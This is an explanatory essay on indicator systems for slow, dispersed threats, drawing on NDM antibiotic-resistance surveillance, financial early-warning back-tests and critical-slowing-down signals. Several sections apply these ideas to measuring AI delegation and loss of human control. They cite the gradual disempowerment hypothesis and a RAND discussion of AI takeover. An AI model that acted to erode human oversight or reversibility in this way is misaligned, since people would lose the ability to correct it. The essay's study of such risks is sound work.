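# Monitoring dispersed, slow-moving threats: indicator systems in health, finance and the environment, and what one for AI delegation would measure

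## Why some threats escape notice, and what an indicator system is

An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly, using a fixed definition, as a proxy for a condition they cannot observe in full. Health agencies use indicators to track antibiotic resistance, financial authorities to track strain across banks and markets, and environmental scientists to track the state of the planet. In all three fields, harm can build up slowly and in many places at once, so a hospital, a bank supervisor or a national ministry each sees only a small part of it and finds no reason to act. Some researchers expect a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI), as organisations hand decisions over to it one at a time.

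### One infection and four hundred

Carbapenems are antibiotics that doctors mostly reserve for serious infections. Some common gut bacteria survive them, often by making an enzyme that breaks them down. In the United States, the usual enzyme since the 1990s has been KPC (*Klebsiella pneumoniae* carbapenemase). A rarer one, NDM (New Delhi metallo-β-lactamase), also defeats some of the drugs that still work against bacteria with KPC. If a doctor prescribes one of those drugs to a patient whose bacteria carry NDM, the treatment fails, and the doctor may never learn why. The US public health agency CDC (2025) warned that clinicians might not suspect NDM because it used to be uncommon, and that many clinical laboratories cannot test for it.

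Even a couple of dozen hospitals together may see very little. *Occurrence of β-lactamases among Enterobacterales isolates from 22 US hospitals* covers 33,701 bacterial samples from ten years. In each of the last three years, only two to seven samples had NDM, so at least fifteen of the 22 hospitals contributed none that year. Over the decade, the share of samples resistant to carbapenems fell from 3.2% to 1.0%.

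In 2018, New York City changed its health code to make laboratories report every carbapenem-resistant case among residents, along with the enzyme if they had tested for it. Devinney, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Notes from the Field*, counted 58 NDM cases in 2019 and 388 in 2024, by which time NDM had overtaken KPC. CDC researchers who pooled reports from 29 states found a similar trend, with NDM cases per head rising by 461% between 2019 and 2023, according to CIDRAP's *US lab data show sharp increase in superbug incidence*. Laboratories later sequenced more than 8,000 of these bacteria and found that most belonged to a handful of strains, as the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) reported in *CDC Sleuthing Helps Decipher Drug-Resistant Infection Rise* (2026). A hospital with one case could not have learned this from its own patient.

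### Dispersed, slow-moving threats

A dispersed, slow-moving threat consists of many small events that accumulate slowly, and no institution is responsible for the whole of it.

The idea comes mostly from political scientists who study crises. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a "creeping crisis" as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, shows up first in smaller events, attracts varying amounts of attention, and gets an inadequate response from authorities. They contrast it with fast-burning crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which have a clear beginning and end. Their examples of creeping crises include antibiotic resistance, climate change and the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments.

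Their definition does not quite contain the third feature, because authorities can respond badly to a problem that plainly belongs to one of them. Boin and colleagues leave open who comes to own a creeping crisis, and in a later book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), they count ownership among the aspects that crisis research has neglected. Finance before the crash of 2008 is a clear case. According to the European Commission's *The mission and organisation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2014), supervisors in Europe worked along national lines and paid too little attention to how financial institutions depended on one another. No supervisor was responsible for the overall risk. Measurement has most to offer in cases like this, because no one's ordinary work would produce the overall figure.

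Such a threat can go unanswered for two reasons, and measurement helps with only one of them. People may not know about the threat. Boin and colleagues describe a chain that runs from having no measurements to seeing no problem, and they call for indicators that would identify a creeping crisis before it erupts. Or people may know about the threat and carry on because they depend on whatever produces it. The paper's examples include cheap antibiotics and carbon-emitting vehicles. Expert agencies then face a political task as well as a scientific one. Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, in *The challenges experts face during creeping crises*, describe the political task as getting a fragmented and elusive crisis onto the agenda.

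### The parts of an indicator system

A working indicator system has six parts: a definition, data collection, a denominator, a comparison, a threshold, and a body obliged to respond. The New York figures illustrate most of them.

The definition sets what counts as a case. New York's health department counted a specimen from a resident if it contained one of five named species and either resisted carbapenems or tested positive for one of the enzymes. A broad definition can hide a sharp rise in one type of case. In the 29-state data, carbapenem-resistant cases of all kinds rose by only 18% while NDM cases grew more than fivefold, so an analyst who tracked only the broad category would have seen little sign of the NDM increase.

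The system must then collect the cases. Its coverage is the share of places, people or decisions that send it data. Coverage is rarely complete, even where the law requires reports. New York laboratories reported 7,114 carbapenem-resistant cases between 2019 and 2024 but supplied enzyme results for 46% of them. The 29-state study left out California, Florida, New York and Texas. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Hard-to-Treat Gut Bacteria Is Rising Faster Than Older Strains in U.S. Hospitals* (2025) notes that the study also missed samples that laboratories never sent and may have counted some patients twice. The wider national data showed a similar trend, however.

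A count means little without a denominator, the total against which to read it. *Healthcare-associated infections and antimicrobial resistance in Canadian acute care hospitals, 2019–2023* reports that infections with carbapenemase-producing bacteria nearly tripled, from 56 to 162, while the number of reporting hospitals rose from 66 to 97. The rate per 10,000 patient-days doubled, from 0.08 to 0.16, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The choice of denominator matters too. New York's 388 NDM cases in 2024 make up 28% of the carbapenem-resistant cases that laboratories reported that year, but 52% of those with an enzyme result. Neither figure can be taken as the true share, because nobody knows whether the untested half resembles the tested half.

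Analysts use comparisons to tell a real change from a change in measurement. If New York's rise in NDM cases had come only from more testing, KPC cases should have risen too, but they stayed between 277 and 332 a year. Devinney and colleagues conclude that testing cannot be the whole explanation, which holds if the laboratories that took up testing looked for both enzymes throughout. Data from a separate CDC programme support their conclusion. *Increase in blaNDM among Carbapenemase-Producing, Carbapenem-Resistant Enterobacterales, United States, 2016–2023* (Ansari, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports the NDM gene in 5.4% of carbapenemase-producing samples in 2016 and 39.8% in 2023. Comparing places can matter as much as comparing years. The city-wide NDM rate in 2024 was 3.8 cases per 100,000 residents, but in Staten Island it had risen from under 1 to 18, according to a conference abstract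 by Devinney, Greendyke and colleagues (2026), *Carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales surveillance and increase in New Delhi Metallo-β-lactamase producing CRE*.

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which somebody has to act. The New York report describes a "notable and sustained increase" but names no such value. The table *Frequency of New Delhi Metallo-β-lactamase–producing Carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales cases* gives yearly counts of 58, 82, 96, 148, 297 and 388 for 2019 to 2024. The doubling in 2023 stands out with hindsight, but a health officer looking at 96 cases in 2021 could reasonably have argued for or against acting. A threshold would have settled that question in advance.

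The last part of an indicator system is a body obliged to respond. New York's health department suggested that doctors consider drugs that work against NDM, which is useful advice but not binding. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the European Union set up in 2010 to oversee the financial system as a whole, has somewhat more power. It can recommend remedial action to governments and regulators, and it then checks whether they comply, under a rule that ESRB's *Recommendations* calls "act or explain". *Early warning system* (2017), from the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), includes preparedness to respond in its definition of a warning system, along with knowledge of the risk, monitoring and communication, and says that the failure of any one of the four could cause the whole system to fail.

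### Dashboards and early-warning systems

Many indicator systems have no warning threshold, some of them by design. A dashboard shows a set of indicators side by side, without a rule that turns them into a warning. An early-warning indicator has a threshold, and crossing it is meant to predict a harmful event in time to act. An early-warning system also includes the people who pass the warning on and respond to it. The ESRB publishes a dashboard of risks to the EU's financial system, and ESRB (2025) opens with a disclaimer that the indicators are "not an early-warning system" and that users may not base "any mechanical form of inference" on them.

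The drawback of this caution is that a dashboard makes no predictions, so nobody can score it. People can count an early-warning indicator's missed crises and false alarms, but a dashboard's value depends on the judgement of whoever reads it. The choice of what to display also shapes that judgement. ESRB (2026) lists three principles for selecting indicators: relevance to policy, availability of data and, "where possible", a forward-looking nature. A risk on which no one yet collects data is therefore unlikely to be included.

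Three established systems provide most of the experience to learn from, and each is weak in a different part.

Surveillance of antimicrobial resistance tracks how often bacteria withstand particular drugs, using laboratory results mainly from patients but also from animals and the environment. It has careful case definitions and a long record of counts, but gaps in coverage are a persistent problem.

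Financial-stability dashboards bring together measures of credit, liquidity, market prices, bank solvency and the links between institutions. The data are plentiful and frequent, but deciding which combination of values indicates trouble is much harder than obtaining them.

In 2009, a group of environmental scientists introduced the planetary-boundaries framework, which identifies the large-scale processes that keep the Earth habitable. For each process, it sets a limit on a control variable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Unlike a dashboard, it has thresholds, but no authority has to act when the world crosses one.

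### AI delegation and loss of human control

AI delegation means letting an AI system decide or do something that a person would otherwise have decided or done. Loss of human control means that people can no longer change or reverse what AI systems do in a function that matters to them. The two are easy to confuse, and an indicator of one can be a poor indicator of the other.

Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide every application for a small loan, so that delegation in that function is 100%. The bank has lost no control if staff can reopen any decision and it could go back to deciding loans by hand next week, having recently practised doing so. But if the loan officers leave over the next ten years and the bank does not replace them, it gradually loses control, until nobody there can judge an application, even though delegation stays at 100% throughout.

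Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research institute RAND, describes the worry in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He says that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of them can add up to no human really deciding anything. People might then be unable to go back, for reasons that include lost skills and the cost of removing AI from all the structures that rely on it. He is describing the end state of a mathematical model and does not claim that anyone has observed it. He also says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, since he can now write apps and simulations he never expected to manage. So delegating more can increase a person's power over events as well as reduce it.

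For this reason, the best medical parallel to a delegated decision is an antibiotic prescription rather than an infection. An infection is harmful in itself, whereas a prescription usually helps the patient, though many reasonable prescriptions together can produce resistance. Counting prescriptions gives a health agency some evidence of the pressure towards resistance, but it cannot replace testing the bacteria. A count of delegated decisions is likewise a proxy indicator. It measures something that may accompany loss of control, and somebody still has to test whether people can intervene.

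The most ambitious version of the worry is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one area then make losses in the others harder to resist, as when firms turn economic power into political power. Humans could permanently lose influence this way without any sudden takeover.

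This remains a hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and mechanisms, and they leave estimating the degree of disempowerment to future work; researchers have since begun to propose measures. The argument depends heavily on how far institutions serve people because they need them. If laws and elections could hold institutions to human interests on their own, the public would not lose its influence just because workers were replaced. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that output could grow quickly while people's say in the economy shrank, so the usual measures of prosperity would look healthy throughout. This matters for designing indicators whether or not the whole argument holds.

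### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method covers both how well indicator systems work and what one for AI would measure. Back-tests, for instance, need a record of past crises, which finance has and AI delegation mostly lacks.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | What could a warning indicator reveal even if every measurement were perfect? |
| Back-tests | Would an indicator have signalled past crises, and how often would it have signalled for nothing? |
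| Case counts | Is a harm that people already know how to recognise becoming more common, and where? |
| Expert-set limits | How far is a measured quantity from the level that specialists judge dangerous? |
| Surveys and registers | Which organisations report using AI, and for which tasks? |
| Usage logs and samples of published content | What do people hand over to AI in practice, at least where someone keeps records? |
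| Tests of human reviewers | Does a person who approves an AI system's work catch its mistakes? |
| Case reports | What went wrong in particular failures, and why did existing monitoring miss it? |

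## Theory: what a warning indicator can and cannot show

Even a perfectly measured indicator can give a poor warning, because the same reading might be followed by a large outbreak in one year and by nothing in another. Engineers who had to separate signals from noise developed a way to score such warnings, and doctors, weather forecasters and economists have since adopted it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

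In any given year, an early-warning indicator either signals or does not, and the event it is meant to predict either follows or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | An event follows | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The indicator signals** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The indicator does not signal** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

Sensitivity is the number of hits divided by the number of years that came before an event. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of quiet years. Each is calculated from one column of the table. But an official who has just received an alarm needs a figure calculated from a row, the share of all alarms that come before an event.

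How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common events are. Suppose events follow 4% of years, and an indicator signals before 75% of them but also in 20% of quiet years. Fifty countries with twenty years of records each give 1,000 country-years. Forty of these come before an event, and the indicator signals in 30 of them. The other 960 are quiet, and it signals in 192 of those. So only 30 of the 222 alarms are right, or about 13.5%.

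An alarm more than triples the probability of an event, from 4% to 13.5%, even though more than six in seven alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since an event follows only 10 of those 778 years, or 1.3%. Catching every event would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 38%. When events are rare, an analyst usually gains more by removing false alarms than by catching the last few events.

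The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence for the probability that a person who matches it is innocent. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a 1968 case in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of a culprit. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, and the California Supreme Court reversed the decision. Even if a given innocent person is very unlikely to fit the description, a city of millions could still contain several people who do.

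### Where to put the threshold

Lowering an indicator's threshold catches more events but produces more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) sets this out in a simple model. (The Bank for International Settlements published a later version of this draft as *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* in 2013.) An authority can make banks build up capital reserves, which has a cost whether or not a crisis comes. If one comes, the reserves prevent part of the damage. Acting is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a crisis, multiplied by the damage the reserves would prevent, exceeds the cost of building them up.

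In the example above, 30 of 222 alarms are right, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile if it would prevent damage of at least 7.4 times the cost of acting. If it would prevent damage of more than about 78 times the cost, the authority should act every year, even without an alarm. The indicator can change a sensible decision only when the damage prevented would be between 7.4 and about 78 times the cost.

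Suppose a stricter threshold would reduce sensitivity to 50% and false alarms to 5%. The authority would act 154 fewer times in the 1,000 country-years but miss ten more events. The stricter threshold is better only if the loss prevented by acting in time is less than 15.4 times the cost of acting.

People rarely know how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic values could justify caring almost entirely about misses or almost entirely about false alarms. Scientists often avoid the question by fixing the false-alarm rate at 5%, as they would in an ordinary significance test. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) calls this habit perilous because it amounts to preferring a missed catastrophe to a false alarm.

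Analysts can compare indicators across all thresholds without knowing how much harm missed events and false alarms cause. They plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold to draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen year before an event has a higher reading than a randomly chosen quiet year.

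The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is useful for ranking indicators, but it is a poor guide to whether an alarm should be trusted because it ignores how rare events are. It also gives weight to thresholds that no one would use. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* therefore describes a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve that fits a policymaker's realistic preferences.

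Drehmann and Juselius want a signal at least a year before a banking crisis, because policies take time to work, and at most five years before, because political support for restraint is hard to sustain during a boom. They also want signals that persist, since officials tend to watch a trend for a while before acting on it. The choice of window affects an indicator's score, so a signal six years before a crisis counts as a false alarm under a five-year limit.

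### Critical slowing down

Scoring an indicator this way requires a record of past events. Some ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that should appear in many kinds of system shortly before a collapse, and so depend less on such a record. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the idea.

Critical slowing down is the increasingly slow recovery of a system as it approaches a tipping point, where a small further push causes a sudden shift to a different state. For example, fishing may increase for years with little visible effect on the size of a fish population, until a slight further increase makes the population collapse. As the population nears that point, it takes longer to grow back after losing the same number of fish to a cold winter. At the tipping point, the recovery rate falls to zero.

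The most direct test would be to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. That is impractical for most natural systems, so analysts study how they respond to the disturbances that happen anyway. A simple model shows what to look for:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, a is the fraction of that distance left after one time step, and the noise is a fresh random shock at each step, with variance s². Half of a disturbance is gone after one step when a = 0.5, but only after about seven steps when a = 0.9. A higher a therefore makes each reading more like the one before it. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation, and in this model it equals a.

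The variance of x rises too, even though the shocks are no larger. If x has variance V at one step, it has variance a²V + s² at the next, because the new shock is independent of what came before. Once the fluctuations are steady, the two variances are equal, so V = s²/(1 − a²). That is 1.33s² at a = 0.5, 5.26s² at a = 0.9 and about 50s² at a = 0.99.

The formula also shows that if the shocks get larger, V rises in proportion while a stays the same, so a period of larger shocks can look like a loss of resilience. Autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the shocks, but it rises if each shock becomes more like the one before. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists this spurious slowing as a known failure of the method, along with missed shifts and false alarms.

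### How well the signals hold up

Scheffer and colleagues report that, in early work, one team found that autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined. But the team had chosen those eight records because they contained an abrupt change, and Boettiger and Hastings showed why this selection matters.

In one study, researchers simulated an animal population under constant conditions, with no approaching tipping point. Very occasionally, a run of bad luck pushed the population below the size from which it could recover, and it died out. The researchers examined the period just before collapse in 266 of these cases, and many showed rising variance and autocorrelation. A population that strays from its normal size usually drifts back, so one that reaches that threshold must get there quickly, through a string of steps in the same direction, which looks like high autocorrelation.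 A rise before every known collapse was therefore weak evidence that a rise predicts collapse, because nobody had looked at the systems that came close to collapsing and recovered.

Experiments can avoid this bias, as Boettiger and Hastings point out, because the experimenters choose their cases before knowing the outcome. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* describes six whole-lake experiments in which researchers added nutrients. Blooms followed in five, and at least one indicator gave advance warning of the peak in all but one instance. The signals therefore occur in whole ecosystems that are being pushed slowly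 towards a shift, but a few comparison lakes are not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

A different objection is that many sudden shifts involve no slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list three ways this can happen: a random fluctuation pushes the system into a different state, conditions change faster than the system can follow, or a single large shock hits it from outside. In some models the system even recovers faster as the shift approaches. When several variables interact, the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

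Even when the theory applies, the data may be too sparse. Boettiger and Hastings used three data sets: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a deteriorating system, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% and counted how many of the records from the deteriorating model each method detected.

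| Data set | Rising variance | Comparison of the two fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% |

An indicator that signalled at random in 5% of cases would also catch about 5% of the deteriorating systems, so rising variance was almost no use for the water fleas and the ice core. Comparing the models worked much better, but this was a best case for both methods because the artificial records exactly matched their assumptions.

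Warning indicators have also performed poorly on field data. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes, treating plant and animal plankton separately. Only four of the eighteen combinations of lake and plankton type showed the kind of transition that the theory describes, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance.

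*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five honey bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. Variance had an AUROC of 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings taken every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation had 0.48 and 0.38. Average hive temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66. These figures are very rough because there were only ten colonies, but the paper's simulations also suggest that the slowing-down signals would need about four years of data to become statistically significant, which is far too long to help a beekeeper.

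Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes defend the signals as probabilistic evidence that resilience is changing, rather than as predictions of collapse. This claim is easier to support, but it gives up most of what people wanted from the method. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) had already objected that a warning that doesn't claim to predict anything is not much use. In the previous section's terms, such a signal would belong on a dashboard.

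For AI delegation, the theory seems more useful for suggesting tests than for raising alarms. We have no good reason to assume that an organisation losing the ability to work without AI passes through a tipping point of this kind. But it is much easier to measure how quickly an office recovers from a small disturbance than to do the same for an ocean. A bank, for example, can switch off its loan-approval system for a day and time how long staff take to catch up.

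### Goodhart's law

An indicator can also stop working because people start to use it. In the 1970s, several central banks tried to steer the economy by setting targets for the money supply, relying on past relationships between money and other economic quantities. Those relationships then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart later explained, in an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

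Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He meant it as an offhand remark, but three decades later he was still applying it, to the European Central Bank (Goodhart, 2006).

The law could affect health surveillance. New York's count of NDM cases depends on how often laboratories test for the enzyme. If the city began to fine hospitals for high counts, a hospital could lower its count most easily by testing less, and the city's count would fall while the bacteria spread. An indicator of human control over AI could fail in a similar way. If a bank required its loan officers to overrule 5% of an AI system's recommendations, they would probably overrule 5%, whether or not they had read the applications. In financial markets, an indicator can fail without a regulator's involvement.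 Scheffer and colleagues note that traders who discover a predictable pattern profit from it, and their trades remove it.

A common remedy is to use several indicators, since many figures are harder to manipulate than one. Combining indicators can also make alarms much more reliable. Suppose four indicators each have 75% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. An alarm that sounds whenever any one of them signals would catch nearly every event but would also sound in 59% of quiet years. Requiring at least three to signal would catch 74% of events, with false alarms in under 3% of quiet years. If events occurred in 4% of years, more than half of the alarms under this stricter rule would be right, compared with 13.5% for a single indicator.

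The case for combining indicators in this way depends mostly on the assumption that they are independent. Four indicators calculated from the same company's reports can all be wrong at once, and one dishonest report can change all four. Real indicators may also disagree too often to be combined like this. Gsell (2016) tested four indicators on five freshwater ecosystems and found that some gave warning years ahead, but the four varied in reliability and seldom agreed. In the nine lakes that O'Brien and colleagues studied, methods that pooled several records did only slightly better than those that used one.

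The other usual remedy is the unannounced audit. People who do not know which records an auditor will check have a reason to keep all of them in order. The sample does not have to be huge. If 1% of records contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But auditors need access to the records and must be able to recognise errors. Organisations also learn what auditors look for. And if managers' bonuses depend on audit results, managers have the same incentive to distort those results as they had to distort the indicator being checked.

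### Threats without precedent

An analyst estimates an indicator's sensitivity as the share of past events it caught. This is impossible if there have been no events, and imprecise if there have been only a few. An indicator that caught three events out of four has an estimated sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. Scheffer and colleagues make a similar point about the climate and ocean circulation, since researchers can watch many lakes shift but have only one Earth to study.

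Quiet years provide limited reassurance. Ten years without an event are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an annual risk as high as 26%. Even that calculation assumes a constant risk, whereas the risk from a slow-moving threat may be growing. False alarms are also hard to count, because a signal with no event that year may have been wrong or may have been an early sign of something still developing.

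There is no agreed list of past cases in which humans lost control over a whole function, such as a country's lending. An indicator of that loss therefore can't be tested against past cases, and any threshold has to rest on argument. Those setting the threshold could work out how likely the loss would have to be to justify the expense of preventing it, although someone would still have to judge the actual likelihood. They could start from a mechanism, such as the number of trained loan officers a bank would need to process applications by hand. Or they could rely on specialists' judgement of where danger begins, as the planetary-boundaries framework does. Nobody can test how accurate such a threshold is in advance, so it helps if those who set it publish their reasoning and critics can say which step they reject.

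Sometimes an indicator can measure a problem directly instead of predicting it. If a bank's staff cannot process a week's loan applications without the AI system, the bank already has a problem, and interpreting that result does not require a history of past collapses. Setting a threshold for such a test takes far less theory than setting one for a statistical precursor.

An authority can also act without waiting for a warning. Drehmann and Juselius note that an authority that lacks reliable indicators and strongly fears missing a crisis may prefer permanent protection, such as high capital requirements for banks. This costs something every year, but it does not depend on anyone recognising the right moment to act.

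## Back-tests: financial-stability indicators against past crises

A back-test applies an indicator to historical data and counts its hits and false alarms. Economists can run such tests because finance has a long record of crises. *CISS* (Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca, 2012) cites an estimate that one occurs somewhere in the world about every five years, and a single crisis can hit many countries at once. Central banks and statistical agencies also hold decades of figures on lending, output and asset prices, so economists can work out what an indicator would have shown in, say, 2005.

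The record of past crises is less reliable than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as a crisis. *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2021) compares three ways of identifying crises in the United States. One counts a banking crisis only if banks were in serious distress and the authorities intervened on a large scale. Another grades distress from 0 to 15, using the wording of half-yearly economic reports. The paper also finds several major episodes of stress that none of the three includes. A back-test that relied on them would treat a signal before one of these episodes as a false alarm.

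### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-known indicator of this kind compares a country's borrowing with its past borrowing. In good years, lenders relax their standards and borrowers expect their incomes to keep rising. *Introducing a composite indicator of cyclical systemic risk in Croatia* (Škrinjarić, 2023) cites research showing that loans made in such years default more often than those made when credit is growing slowly. A long lending boom can therefore leave many banks with bad loans at the same time.

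The first step in the calculation is to divide total credit to households and non-financial firms by the country's gross domestic product (GDP) over the last four quarters. If they owe €1.5 trillion and GDP is €1 trillion, the ratio is 150%.

This ratio often rises for decades as a financial system develops, so a high value need not mean trouble. The next step is to estimate its slow trend, usually with a method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter finds the trend values τ that make this sum as small as possible:

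Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ · Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

Here y is the ratio in each quarter. The first part grows when the trend departs from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. λ sets how much smoothness matters. If λ is zero, the trend matches the ratio exactly, and if λ is very large, the trend is almost a straight line. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but ESRB (2026) uses 400,000 for credit. The cycles that the filter treats as temporary lengthen with the fourth root of λ, so this 250-fold increase makes them about four times as long. Škrinjarić puts the implied credit cycle at 30 years.

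The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter. Otherwise the trend for 2006 would depend partly on the crash of 2008, and the back-test would use information that nobody had in 2006.

The gap is the ratio minus the trend. If the ratio is 150% and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis explain in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* that Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, uses the gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Authorities raise the extra amount, called the countercyclical buffer, during a boom and release it in a crisis so that banks can take losses without cutting off lending.

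A simple schedule would require no buffer for gaps up to 2 points and a 2.5% buffer for gaps of 10 points or more. In between, the buffer would rise linearly, reaching 1.25% at a gap of 6 points. The percentage applies to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. At a gap of 6 points, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra €1.25 billion of capital.

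### What the tests found

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, did much of the testing behind this choice. In *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared the gap with other measures of the economy, bank profits and losses, and market prices, and found that the gap was the best guide to when banks should build up capital.

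Their noise-to-signal ratio divides an indicator's false-alarm rate by the share of crises it catches, so a lower ratio is better. Multiplying an indicator's published ratio by its published share of crises caught gives its approximate false-alarm rate.

| Indicator | Crises signalled in advance | Noise-to-signal ratio | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap (10 points or more) | 67% | 0.16 | 11% |
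| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 69% | 0.23 | 16% |
| Property prices relative to trend | 77% | 0.33 | 25% |
| GDP growth | 90% | 0.60 | 54% |
| Credit spreads | 75% | 0.79 | 59% |

GDP growth caught the most crises, but only because it signalled more than half the time when no crisis followed. The gap missed a third of crises but rarely gave false alarms. An alarm from the gap multiplies the odds of a crisis by about six, and one from GDP growth by less than two (the multiplier is one divided by the noise-to-signal ratio). If crises followed 4% of years, as in the earlier example, about one in five of the gap's alarms would be right.

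These results are stronger evidence that the gap outperforms other indicators than that it will work equally well in future crises. People who choose a threshold after seeing past crises tend to choose one that fits those crises. The crises are also not independent. The 2008 crash hit many countries at once, so an indicator's rise in all of them may count as only one successful test.

Later research has challenged the use of the gap. *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima, 2017) tested it again on 34 countries and proposed using growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio instead, which avoids having to define a long-run trend. Several studies that Škrinjarić cites found that excessive credit growth combined with overvalued property gave the best warning. People mostly buy property with borrowed money, and higher prices increase its value as collateral, which lets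 them borrow more. When prices fall, banks face both more defaults and less valuable collateral.

### Using the gap in real time

The gap's weaknesses are easiest to see from the position of an official who has to set a buffer this quarter.

A recession can widen the gap without anyone borrowing more. Suppose credit in the earlier example stays at €1.5 trillion while GDP falls by 5%, to €950 billion. The ratio rises from 150% to almost 158%. If the trend barely moves, the gap rises from 6 points to nearly 14, and the simple schedule doubles the required buffer to 2.5% just as banks begin to suffer losses. For this reason, the ESRB warns users to interpret the gap with particular care in a downturn.

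After a long credit boom, the gap can also fail to show the next one, because the trend rises during the boom and falls only slowly afterwards. Suppose the ratio drops back to 150% after a crash while the trend is still at 175%. The ratio could then rise by 20 points and the gap would still be negative. Škrinjarić reports that the long expansion before 2008 biased later gaps in this way, so a rule that relied on them might activate the buffer too late.

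The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. The filter can compare a quarter in the middle of the record with what came before and after, but the latest quarter has nothing after it, so a few unusual readings can pull the trend towards them. Škrinjarić cites several economists on this end-point problem, including Edge and Meisenzahl (2011). Because of it, an official cannot treat today's gap as a precise measure of excess borrowing. It does not necessarily invalidate the BIS tests, because those used a backward-looking trend, with the same weakness that officials would have faced. If the underlying GDP figures are later revised, however, a back-test that uses the revised figures will make the indicator look more reliable than it would have been at the time.

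Finally, using the same λ for every country assumes that credit cycles are equally long everywhere, although research suggests that they differ. Short or broken data records are a further problem. According to the ESRB, the gap performs strongly across a large sample of banking sectors but can be uninformative for individual countries. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, for example, banks removed so many bad loans from their books after the crises of the late 1990s that the gap became distorted.

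Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but argue that some misunderstand what the buffer is for and what role the gap plays in setting it. The gap is a guide, and officials can depart from it. Drehmann, Borio and colleagues had already concluded in an earlier BIS paper, *Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, that a fully rule-based buffer might not be possible and that some judgement seemed inevitable. The European authorities in one survey that Škrinjarić cites used between 6 and 35 indicators to assess the build-up of risk. This protects them from the quirks of a single formula but makes their decisions harder to back-test, because nobody can rerun a committee's judgement on data from 1990.

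### Measuring stress that has already arrived

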